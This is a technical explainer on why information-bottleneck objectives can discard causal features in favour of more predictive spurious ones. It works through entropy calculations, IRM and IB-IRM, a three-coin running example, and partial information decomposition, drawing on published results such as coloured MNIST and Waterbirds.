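# Why information-bottleneck objectives discard causal features when a spurious feature becomes more predictive

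## The information bottleneck, causal features and spurious features

The information bottleneck is a machine learning method that trains a model to keep the part of its input that predicts an answer and discard the rest. The model keeps what predicts well in the training data, which may not predict well elsewhere. The usual example is a classifier that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels on sand. The classifier can therefore reach a low error using either the animal's shape or the colour of the ground, but only the shape still works when a cow is on a beach.

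The cow-and-camel case is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained no cow-and-camel classifier in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, though later papers often describe the case as their experiment. They ran a commercial image tagger on a few pictures of cows. The tagger gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 in an alpine pasture, but omitted it from its top five labels for two pictures taken by the sea.

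The measurements came from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that stay in one place, so the background barely changes. A network trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine others. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. Background is a likely cause, but lighting and camera type also differ between sites, and the experiment does not separate these factors. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same data, together with images from African savanna, to test how well wildlife classifiers handle a change of region.

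### Environments and the two kinds of feature

An environment is a data source with its own distribution, such as one camera site, one hospital or one country's photographs. Researchers commonly shuffle data from all environments together before training, but Arjovsky and colleagues argued that this destroys useful evidence. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength suggests that it may not hold in a third.

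Write X for the input, Y for the label and f for a predictor. The risk of f in environment e, written R_e(f), is its average loss there, for example the share of pictures it gets wrong. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the f with the lowest average risk over the training environments. Out-of-distribution error is the worst case over a much larger set, which includes environments nobody has sampled:

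R_OOD(f) = max over all environments e of R_e(f).

That larger set of environments has to be restricted somehow, because for any classifier one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of its output (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). The usual restriction is that the relation between the label and a causal feature C stays fixed. A causal feature is a part of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. For example, the probability of "cow" given the animal's shape does not depend on the country. A spurious feature S predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change in other environments, as it does for the ground. Many papers call C the invariant feature, which is more accurate because a stable feature is not always a cause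 of the label.

Ordinary training can put most of its weight on S even when C is observed. In a small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X1 has variance σ², the label Y equals X1 plus noise of the same variance, and an effect X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on both variables gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. The effect gets more weight because less noise separates it from the label. Regression on X1 alone predicts less well in training, but its coefficient is 1 in every environment, and its error stays bounded under interventions on X2.

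### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a feature tells about a label, and how much it costs to keep, one needs a unit. The entropy of a variable A is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

the average uncertainty about A in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, because most of its tosses are no surprise. For a two-sided coin whose rarer side has probability p, the shorthand is h(p), so h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.1) = 0.469.

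Now let someone toss a fair coin out of sight, and let a witness report the result, wrongly one time in four. After the report, some doubt remains. The conditional entropy H(coin | report) measures it, and here it equals h(0.25) = 0.811 bits. The mutual information is the reduction in doubt:

I(coin; report) = H(coin) − H(coin | report) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

A witness who errs one time in ten supplies 0.531 bits, nearly three times as much. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the report reduces uncertainty about the coin by as much as learning the coin reduces uncertainty about the report. It also doesn't depend on whether the correlation is positive or negative, so a witness who is always wrong supplies the full bit, provided the listener knows to reverse the report. This becomes a problem when environments differ, because a report that should be reversed in one environment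 may be correct in another.

### The bottleneck objective

An encoder turns the input X into a representation Z, and a classifier then predicts Y from Z alone. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing the encoder so as to

minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

I(X;Z) is the number of bits about the input X that the representation Z keeps. I(Z;Y) is the number of bits Z provides about the label Y, and β sets how much weight I(Z;Y) gets relative to I(X;Z). At β = 0, information about the label has no weight, and the optimal encoder maps every input to a single point. As β grows, finer detail becomes worth keeping. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) starts from an equivalent formulation, which fixes a minimum for I(Z;Y) and looks for the representation with the smallest I(X;Z)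 that meets it.

With β in this position, as in the original form, a small β means strong compression, and every value of β below follows that convention. Some papers use the opposite convention. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which made the method practical for neural networks, maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), so a large β means strong compression. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, do the same and let β run from 0 to 1, as does *InfoCons* (2025). The tutorial by Goldfeld and Polyanskiy uses one convention in its opening sections and the other in its discussion of variational methods. Each β is the reciprocal of the other, so β = 0.01 in the opposite convention is β = 100 in the original form. A reader who misses the switch will mistake a result about strong compression for one about weak compression.

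The price term becomes simpler when the encoder involves no randomness. Mutual information splits into two entropies,

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X),

and if each input always gives the same representation, nothing about Z is in doubt once X is known. Then H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(Z), as Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, spell out. Keeping a feature therefore costs as many bits as the feature has entropy, whether or not those bits concern the label.

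When the encoder is noisy, H(Z) is larger than I(X;Z). Tishby and colleagues warned that H(Z) is normally not the quantity to minimise. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, minimised it deliberately, on the grounds that the goal is often to limit the bits needed to store Z, not the bits needed to transmit X. Their objective differs from the original by exactly H(Z|X), the encoder's own noise, and its solutions are deterministic encoders.

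Neural networks bring a further complication because their representations are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous variable has no lower limit. A network can shrink all its outputs towards zero and drive the entropy to minus infinity without losing any information. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) adds a little Gaussian noise to the representation to give the entropy a lower bound. For features with a few discrete values, the identity I(X;Z) = H(Z) holds without this noise.

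### Adding invariance: IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM

The bottleneck objective makes no mention of environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, is built around them. Let Φ be the encoder, so that Z = Φ(X), and let w be the classifier on top of it. IRM solves

minimise the average of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,
subject to: w is an optimal classifier on Φ(X) in every training environment.

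For the common loss functions, the constraint means that the expected label for a given value of Z is the same in each environment. The animal's shape meets this condition, but the colour of the ground does not, because green ground makes "cow" more likely in one country than in the other. The constraint contains its own optimisation problem, so in practice a penalty replaces it. If scaling the model's output up or down would lower the risk in an environment, the classifier is not optimal there, and the penalty grows with the square of the slope of the risk with respect to the scale.

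Ahuja and colleagues turned the entropy of the representation into the thing to minimise and made prediction a constraint. Their IB-IRM, in the form in which Deng and Jia restate it, is

minimise the sum of H(Φ(X)) over the training environments,
subject to: the average risk is at most r,
and w is an optimal classifier on Φ(X) in every training environment.

IB-ERM is the same problem without the last line. (The original version penalises the entropy of the classifier's output instead of the representation's, which made linear models easier to analyse.) It selects the lowest-entropy predictor among those with risk at most r. If the two labels are equally common and r = 0.5, a constant representation meets the threshold and is selected because its entropy is zero. If r is the lowest risk any predictor can reach, only the best predictors qualify. A strict threshold therefore has roughly the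 same effect as a large β.

For training, Ahuja and colleagues replace the constraints with a weighted sum of the risk, the IRM penalty and the variance of the output. They use variance in place of entropy because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all continuous variables with a given variance, so a small variance keeps the entropy small. A larger weight on the variance term means stronger compression.

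Compression is added to IRM because looking for stable features is not always enough. IRM has a guarantee for linear regression but fails on some simple classification problems, and Ahuja and colleagues explained the failure with a two-feature example. Let C be a fair coin, let the label equal C exactly, and let S be a copy of C that is right in, say, 90% of cases. Take a classifier that gives C a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0.9, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches 0.95. It is correct on all four combinations of C and S, so its error is zero in every training environment. Since no classifier can have a lower error, it satisfies the IRM constraint, even though it relies heavily on S. If S takes the value 2 in a new environment, the sum is 1.8 even when C is 0, and the prediction is wrong.

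Entropy distinguishes the candidates that IRM cannot. A representation that keeps both features has an entropy of 1 + h(0.1) = 1.469 bits. C alone has an entropy of 1 bit and gives zero error. S alone also has an entropy of 1 bit but gives a 10% error. C is therefore the lowest-entropy representation with zero error, and the bottleneck selects it without the invariance constraint.

The same paper contains an example in which compression has the opposite effect. Let the label be the exclusive-or of two causal bits (1 when exactly one of them is 1), flipped with probability q, and let S be a copy of the label, flipped with a smaller probability that varies between environments. Encoding the two causal bits takes 2 bits and predicts the label with error q, whereas encoding S takes 1 bit and predicts it with lower error. An encoder able to compute the exclusive-or could reduce the causal information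 to 1 bit, but its predictions would still be less accurate than those from S. The bottleneck alone therefore keeps S and drops the causal features. The invariance constraint rules S out because the relation between S and the label changes across environments. Ahuja and colleagues used the two examples to argue for combining the bottleneck with the invariance constraint. They proved that the combined method, IB-IRM, finds the causal features in both kinds of problem under certain conditions, though Deng and Jia later constructed cases where it does not.

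### Fully and partially informative causal features

The two examples differ in whether S adds information about the label Y once C is known. Causal features are fully informative when, given C, the rest of the input is independent of Y in every environment, so H(Y|C,S) = H(Y|C). They are partially informative when, in some environment, the rest of the input still reduces uncertainty about Y after C is known. The papers abbreviate the two cases as FIIF (fully informative invariant features) and PIIF (partially informative invariant features).

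Two causal diagrams show how each case arises. In the first, arrows run from C to Y and from C to S. The animal's shape determines the label, and the kind of animal also determines where it grazes and hence what ground appears in the picture. Once the animal's shape is known, the ground adds no information about the label. In the second diagram, arrows run from C to Y and from Y to S. If the label depends on C with some random noise, and S depends on the resulting label, then S carries information about the noise that C does not. Deng and Jia also consider a variant in which S causes C, and C alone still determines the label up to noise. In that variant, as in the first diagram, the causal feature is fully informative.

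Label noise matters as much as the direction of the causal arrows in determining whether the spurious feature S adds information beyond the causal feature C. If C determines the label Y exactly, then H(Y|C) = 0 and S gives no further information about Y, even when S is an effect of Y.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels are of the fully informative kind, because annotators look at the object and not at its surroundings. The exception they give is a blurred picture, where an annotator may use the background to guess what the object is. Their view is reasonable for photographs of animals, but it fits less well when the label doesn't come from the image. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray whose label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

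A spurious feature S can carry more information about the label Y than the causal feature C only if C is partially informative. When C is fully informative, S is related to Y only through C, so I(S;Y) is at most I(C;Y) by the data processing inequality. S may still take fewer bits to encode than C.

### A running example with two noisy copies of a coin

The simplest problem of that kind has three binary variables. The label Y is a fair coin flip. The causal feature C disagrees with Y 25% of the time in every environment, while the spurious feature S disagrees with Y at a rate ε that depends on the environment. Given Y, the errors in C and S are independent. C and S correspond to the two witnesses in the coin-toss example.

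Each feature is a fair coin flip, so keeping either one alone requires exactly 1 bit. C provides 1 − h(0.25) = 0.189 bits of information about the label and S provides 1 − h(ε), so S is the better predictor whenever ε is below 0.25.

The rates come from a widely used benchmark, the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. They gave each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a provisional label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final one. They coloured each image red or green according to the final label, with a flip rate of 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. This is the chain from C to Y to S, with the digit's class as C and the colour as S. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) notes that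 the coloured image holds exactly the same information as the figure and colour together. The three-coin version reduces the figure to its class, leaving out slant, thickness and everything else about the handwriting.

| Environment | ε | Error when predicting from C | Error when predicting from S | I(C;Y) in bits | I(S;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 0.189 | 0.278 |
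| Training 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 10% | 0.189 | 0.531 |
| Test | 0.9 | 25% | 90% | 0.189 | 0.531 |

The errors in the table are for the rule that predicts the label to be equal to the feature. C is only partially informative. In the second training environment, given only C = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.75. This probability rises to 0.96 if S is also 1 and falls to 0.25 if S is 0. S therefore adds information beyond C, and when the two features differ, the label is more likely to match S.

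S carries as many bits about the label in the test environment as in the second training environment, but its relationship to the label is reversed, so the rule learned in training is wrong nine times in ten. A bottleneck objective measures the amount of information in the training data, which cannot distinguish the 0.531 bits from a relationship that will reverse from the 0.189 bits from one that will not.

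## Why a stronger spurious feature makes the causal feature not worth its cost

A bottleneck objective penalizes every bit of information about the input that a representation keeps. A feature that would improve prediction enough to outweigh this penalty on its own may not do so when the representation already holds another feature that predicts the same label. A causal feature C can therefore drop out of the representation even though its relation to the label Y has not changed.

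### The gain and the cost of one more feature

An encoder that either keeps or drops each whole feature has four possible representations: nothing, the causal feature C, the spurious feature S, or both. Since this encoder adds no noise, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), and the quantity to minimise is H(Z) − β I(Z;Y), which Strouse and Schwab studied. An encoder that can keep part of a feature has more options and responds more gradually to β.

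Suppose the representation already holds S. The chain rule splits both terms of the objective into a part due to S and a part that C adds:

I(C,S;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(Y;C|S)
H(C,S) = H(S) + H(C|S)

The gain from adding C is therefore I(Y;C|S), the information C gives about the label beyond what S gives. The cost is H(C|S), the uncertainty about C that remains given S. Adding C lowers the objective only if

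β × I(Y;C|S) > H(C|S).

The retention threshold (not a standard term) is the smallest β at which C is worth keeping. It equals H(C|S) / I(Y;C|S), the extra bits needed to encode C once S is encoded, divided by the extra information C then provides about Y.

The gain from adding C to S is H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S), so it can never exceed H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the label that remains once S is known. As S comes closer to determining the label, that uncertainty goes to zero, and so does the gain, however well C predicts the label on its own.

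The cost has no such ceiling, because it also includes whatever in C does not concern the label:

H(C|S) = I(Y;C|S) + H(C|S,Y).

The last term is the uncertainty about C that remains once S and the label are known. Dividing by the gain gives a retention threshold of 1 plus the ratio of these irrelevant bits to the useful ones. If the useful bits approach zero and the irrelevant bits do not, the threshold grows without limit.

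This doesn't happen if C has no irrelevant bits. In the first two-feature example of Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals C exactly, so any information C adds to S is also information about the label. Gain and cost then shrink together, and the threshold stays at 1 unless S is perfect. Real causal features usually do contain irrelevant bits. The shape of a handwritten digit includes slant and thickness, which take bits to encode but don't help predict its class. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) argues that because the colour of the coloured digits has lower entropy than their shape, a system trained on the bottleneck objective alone may rely on colour and overlook the digit.

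### The running example in numbers

In the three-coin problem, C is wrong about the label 25% of the time and S at a rate ε. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

0.25 × (1 − ε) + 0.75 × ε = 0.25 + ε/2.

The cost of adding C to S is therefore h(0.25 + ε/2). S and C are independent given the label, so the irrelevant part of this cost is h(0.25) = 0.811 bits for every ε. The rest, h(0.25 + ε/2) − 0.811, is the gain. At ε = 0.1, the cost is h(0.3) = 0.881 bits and the gain is 0.070 bits, so the threshold is 0.881/0.070 = 12.6.

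The figures in the next table and those below it come from applying these formulas to the three-coin problem, not from published measurements.

| ε | I(S;Y) | Ceiling on the gain, H(Y\|S) | Gain, I(Y;C\|S) | Cost, H(C\|S) | Retention threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.189 | 1.000 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.143 | 0.954 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.070 | 0.881 | 12.6 |
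| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.008 | 0.819 | 105 |

At ε = 0.5, S is pure noise, so C is as useful as it would be alone. From that row to the last, the gain from C falls by a factor of 24, while its cost falls by only 18%. For small ε, the threshold for β is roughly 1/ε, so if S makes a tenth as many errors, β has to be about ten times as large for the objective to keep C.

In an equal mix of the coloured-digit benchmark's two training environments, the spurious feature is wrong 15% of the time and the threshold is 9.2.

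At ε = 0.1, the 0.070 bits that C adds to S come entirely from changes in confidence. If S is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Learning C as well raises this to 0.96 if C agrees with S and lowers it to 0.75 if it doesn't. Both values are above one half, so the predicted label stays the same, and the best classifier has a 10% error rate with or without C. If the gain were measured in error rate instead of bits, it would be zero for every ε below 0.25, and no weight on prediction, however large, would justify keeping C.

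### All four choices at β = 10

The threshold only covers the choice between keeping both features and keeping S alone, but the encoder could also keep C alone or nothing. The next table gives H(Z) − 10 × I(Z;Y) for each choice, and the lowest value is optimal.

| ε | Nothing | C alone | S alone | Both | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 | C alone |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −1.36 | Both |
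| 0.1 | 0 | −0.89 | −4.31 | −4.13 | S alone |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.89 | −8.19 | −7.45 | S alone |

The column for C alone is constant because nothing about C changes from row to row. When S is useless, the encoder keeps C and discards S. When S is as good as C, each feature adds enough to the other that the encoder keeps both. When S is better still, the encoder discards C. It switches from C alone to both at an ε of about 0.29, and from both to S alone at about 0.135. The pooled benchmark's ε of 0.15 is just above the second threshold, so the encoder still keeps C, but a modest increase in compression would make it discard C.

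The features swap roles because they take the same number of bits to encode but add different amounts of information about the label. At ε = 0.1, adding either feature to the other takes 0.881 more bits, but adding S gains 0.412 bits about the label, while adding C gains only 0.070. Adding S therefore improves the objective from β = 2.1 upwards, and adding C only from 12.6. Between these values, an encoder that holds both features does better by dropping C.

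The next table shows what happens when the correlation reverses, as in the benchmark's test environment, after training at ε = 0.1. Its last column gives the best performance a classifier on each representation could achieve if it had to work in both environments.

| Representation | Error in training (ε = 0.1) | Error at test (ε = 0.9) | Lowest worst-case error of any classifier on it |
|---|---|---|---|
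| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C alone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| S alone | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 10% | 90% | 25% |

Keeping both features gives the same 90% test error as keeping S alone, because the classifier fitted in training follows S whenever the two disagree. The two representations differ only in the last column. A new classifier can still use C if the representation holds both features, which gives a 25% error in every environment, whereas no classifier can guarantee better than guessing from S alone.

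### Adding S and dropping C are separate events

Ordinary training is enough to make the representation include S, because S adds information about the label that C lacks. Ordinary training rewards prediction and does not penalize bits, which corresponds to a very large β. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the same reason for adding an invariance constraint, noting that without one, the representation may include the spurious feature because it lowers the training risk.

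Ordinary training, however, does not remove C. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) derives the best unconstrained predictor for the same two-bit version of the coloured digits, with labels of −1 and 1, squared loss and the two training environments pooled. The predictor outputs 0.889 when both features are 1, and −0.308 when C is 1 and S is −1. The sign follows S, and after the reversal the predictor's loss is 0.985, against 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero. But the size of the output depends on C, so the predictor still uses C.

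Trained networks often behave this way too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image classifier without a bottleneck penalty on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in 95% of training images, the classifier's accuracy on the worst group of test images, such as water birds on land, was 73.8%. On plain grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%. When the background matched in every training image, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network had relied on the background, yet it could recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

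That network had been pretrained on a large general image collection, so it may have already learned features of birds. The same team therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with two halves, where the top half held an easy spurious digit and the bottom half a harder causal image. When the spurious digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks misclassified every image with mismatched halves. A simple classifier fitted to those networks' internal features could still recover the causal half when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. At correlations of 95% and 99%, it recovered the causal half in all three versions.

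Other results make it harder to count on C surviving ordinary training. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows theoretically that ordinary training learns the causal features well only if their noise is much smaller than that of the spurious ones. The running example fails this condition because C is the noisier feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues on medical images. Retraining could improve accuracy on the worst groups, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

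Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured separately how networks learn a spurious feature and how they forget the causal one. They exposed the early part of a network to data with a shortcut, trained the rest on clean data, and compared the error with that of a network trained only on clean data. They call the difference core feature forgetting, and it measures how much causal information the early part has lost. A reverse comparison measures how strongly the early part pushes the rest towards the shortcut. Across four network designs and three image datasets, shallow layers contributed mostly to learning the spurious feature and deeper layers mostly to forgetting the causal one. None of these networks had an explicit bottleneck term, so some forgetting happens without one.

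One possible reason is that the network learns the spurious feature faster. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, while a third input agrees with the label in nearly all examples. They proved that gradient descent learns the third input first and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which leaves little training signal for learning the exclusive-or. If the share of exceptions, where the third input disagrees with the label, shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with as much data as the network would need to learn the exclusive-or without the shortcut. They also found preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions is constant, the network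 eventually learns the exclusive-or but also keeps the shortcut.

Slow learning can also make a model lose C, but under a bottleneck penalty, dropping C is the optimal solution to the objective. At ε = 0.1 and β = 10, keeping S alone gives the lowest objective value of the four choices, and neither more data from the same source nor longer training will change that.

When the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly (ε = 0), the gain from C is zero, so any penalty on bits, however small, excludes C. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) approaches this limit through the minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary of the input that keeps all its information about the label. The paper shows that, for biased training data, this statistic can lack features that it would contain for unbiased data, even if the rule from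 input to label is the same in both and only the mix of inputs differs.

Their synthetic test illustrates the limit well. The input is a sequence of chunks, each with a number at either end. The label is a digit the model can compute by taking a difference for each chunk and adding the differences. In the biased training data, one chunk carries a special marker and its own difference always equals the label. An ordinary recurrent network reached 100% accuracy on this data but only 10.26%, about chance for ten digits, when the marked chunk was no longer special. This shows that the network did not use the full rule, but not whether its representation kept any information about the other chunks, since nobody refitted a classifier to check.

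Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary training approximates the bottleneck objective. If so, the two events would be harder to distinguish. But their derivation assumes a particular link between the probability of an input and the probability of its representation, and they concede that training usually omits the term this link produces. They therefore rely on earlier reports that networks spontaneously compress their inputs during training. The evidence from Waterbirds suggests that such compression, if it occurs, is often too weak to remove the causal feature.

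### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

In every row of the tables, I(C;Y) is 0.189 bits. C has not become less related to the label. What has changed is how much of its information S already supplies, and a theory called partial information decomposition gives names to the parts. It splits what two features jointly tell about a label into four amounts, none of them negative:

I(Y;C,S) = unique to C + unique to S + redundant + synergistic.

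Redundant information is available from either feature, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together, like a coded message and its key. The information in a single feature is its unique information plus the redundant information.

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all of these using three fair coin flips as the prediction target. One observer sees the first flip, the second flip and a scrambled version of the third. The other sees the second flip and the key that undoes the scrambling. The first flip is then one bit of unique information, the second is one redundant bit, and the third is one synergistic bit.

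Such clean cases need no further definition of unique information, but noisy features do. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) says that C has unique information about the label Y if there is some bet on the label in which a person who sees C can expect to do better than a person who sees S. The amount of unique information is the smallest value of I(Y;C|S) across all joint distributions that preserve how C and S each relate to Y but let the dependence between C and S vary. It is zero exactly when adding random noise to S can produce something that predicts the label just as C does.

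This last condition applies to the running example. At ε = 0.1, flipping S at random 18.75% of the time produces a variable that is wrong about the label 25% of the time, just like C. An equivalent of C can therefore be made from S, so C has no unique information. The same holds for every ε up to 0.25.

| ε | Unique to C | Unique to S | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
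| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.730 | 0.189 | 0.008 |

Bertschinger and colleagues also show that the gain from adding a feature, here I(Y;C|S), is always its unique information plus the synergistic information. When ε is 0.25 or lower, all 0.189 bits that C carries about Y are redundant with S, so the whole gain is synergy. This synergy comes from comparing the two features, because the prediction is more reliable when they agree than when they disagree. As S becomes more predictive, the comparison adds less information, until the gain is smaller than the penalty for keeping C.

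In the row for ε = 0.25, the two features err independently and equally often, so neither has unique information under this definition, although most people would say that each contributes something. Other definitions exist. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) defines redundancy as the most information a variable can have about the label without being more useful than either feature for any decision. In the running example this gives the same 0.189 bits whenever ε is 0.25 or less, but in general the two definitions can give different values. The gain and the cost are ordinary conditional information and entropy, so they don't depend on which definition is used.

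Halder, Hamman and colleagues propose the unique information in S as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. On Waterbirds, they found that the unique information in the background was much larger than any information in the bird itself, and that it dropped sharply when they reweighted the data to balance the groups. The measure indicates when a model can benefit from using S, but whether the model drops C also depends on β and on how many bits it takes to encode C. In the running example, S has unique information as soon as ε falls below 0.25, but at β = 10 the encoder keeps C until ε falls to about 0.135.

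### What S can hold in each causal diagram

In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) connected this decomposition to the two causal diagrams and based a training method that rewards redundancy on that connection. They proved two lemmas.

The first concerns fully informative causal features, where I(Y;S|C) is zero by assumption. The unique information in S is a minimum that cannot exceed I(Y;S|C), so it is also zero. S may still have redundant information, but any information it carries about the label is also available from C. In their example, Y equals C and S is a noisy copy of C.

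The second concerns partially informative causal features. Here S may have more, less or the same amount of information about the label as C, and the same is true of their unique information. The proof is an example in which the label is C plus Gaussian noise and S is the label plus other Gaussian noise. If the noise added to C is much larger than the noise added to the label, S is more informative than C.

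S need not be much more predictive than C. If C and both noise terms have variance 1, C provides 0.5 bits about the label and S provides 0.79. The noise in S would need a variance of 2 for the two features to be equally informative.

The lemmas also show two ways that S can displace C. In the running example, C is partially informative, and S displaces it by supplying more information for the same number of bits. S can't supply more information than a fully informative C, so it can displace C only by using fewer bits. For example, suppose the label is still C flipped 25% of the time, but S is now a copy of C that is wrong 10% of the time. S then supplies 0.119 bits about the label against 0.189 for C, and each uses 1 bit, so C alone has a lower objective value than S alone at every positive β.

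## The entropy conditions under which the causal feature is lost

In IB-ERM and IB-IRM, a spurious feature S can displace the causal feature C if only S meets the risk threshold r, or if both meet it and S has lower entropy. Whether either happens depends on how S arises, how noisy it is, and what functions of the input the encoder can compute.

### When compression selects the causal feature

In the two-bit example of Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals C, and S is a noisy copy of C. Infinitely many linear classifiers that put some weight on S make no training errors. Adding training environments of the same kind doesn't narrow them down, because each classifier has zero error there too. Penalizing the entropy of the classifier's output rules them out, because any weight on S raises that entropy without lowering the error.

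Ahuja and colleagues extended this result to linear models with many features. For fully informative causal features, their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The input X is an invertible linear mixture of two vectors, C and S.
- The label is 1 if w·C ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, for a fixed vector w. Noise then flips it with a probability q below one half, the same in every environment and independent of C and S.
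- The training values of C are bounded, and they all keep some minimum distance from the boundary w·C = 0.
- Every value that C takes in a new environment has occurred in some training environment.
- In training, S = AC + W, where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero. If the variables are discrete, each component of W takes at least two values.

If r = q and the risk is the error rate, every solution of IB-ERM and of IB-IRM has an error of q in every environment, and no classifier can guarantee less. Ordinary training and IRM also have solutions that rely on S and fail. (A second part of the theorem covers partially informative causal features, for which IB-ERM fails too.)

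The proof is short. A linear model with weights a on C and b on S outputs

a·C + b·S = (a + bA)·C + b·W.

Dropping the term b·W leaves every prediction the same. When C is on the positive side of the boundary, the original output is at least zero for every value of W. Since W averages to zero, (a + bA)·C is the average of those outputs, so it is also at least zero. The same argument works on the negative side.

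The entropy, however, falls, because for independent U and V, H(U + V) exceeds H(U) by I(U + V; V), the information that the sum gives about V. This information is positive whenever both variables take at least two values, because the largest possible sum can only occur when V is at its maximum. For any model that puts weight on S, there is therefore another with the same error and lower entropy.

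The proof relies mainly on the assumption S = AC + W, which makes S a linear function of C plus noise. An encoder can therefore get anything useful in S directly from C, without encoding W. The proof also needs W to be independent of C. The two-bit example doesn't strictly meet these conditions, because its noise flips S instead of adding to it, but comparing the entropies directly gives the same answer.

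The assumption about new values of C is there because a gap between the two classes leaves room for many boundaries that fit the training data, and a new value of C in the gap could belong to either class. Ahuja and colleagues proved that without this assumption no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q. Deng and Jia showed that a weaker assumption is enough for an encoder that keeps only C: every linear rule on C that is optimal on the pooled training data is also optimal in the new environment.

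Because of compression, the theorem needs no such assumption about S. If every combination of C and S in the new environment had already occurred in training, ordinary training would also succeed, even if it placed some weight on S.

### Sparse rules and the overlap they need

A more recent theorem supports a similar preference by counting features instead of bits. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Suppose the true rule is k-sparse and the labels contain no noise. The number of training examples needed is then, up to logarithmic factors,

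(d + k log n) / ε,

where d measures how flexible the rules on any k features are (their VC dimension). With that many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule that fits all of them has an error of at most ε. This holds for the training distribution and for any test distribution that matches it on the features used by the learned rule or the true rule. All other features can change arbitrarily.

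A learned rule can fail at test time even if the training and test data match on the features the true rule uses. Suppose the label equals x₁, and a second bit x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ exclusive-or x₂" fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is 1 at test time, this rule is wrong every time, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

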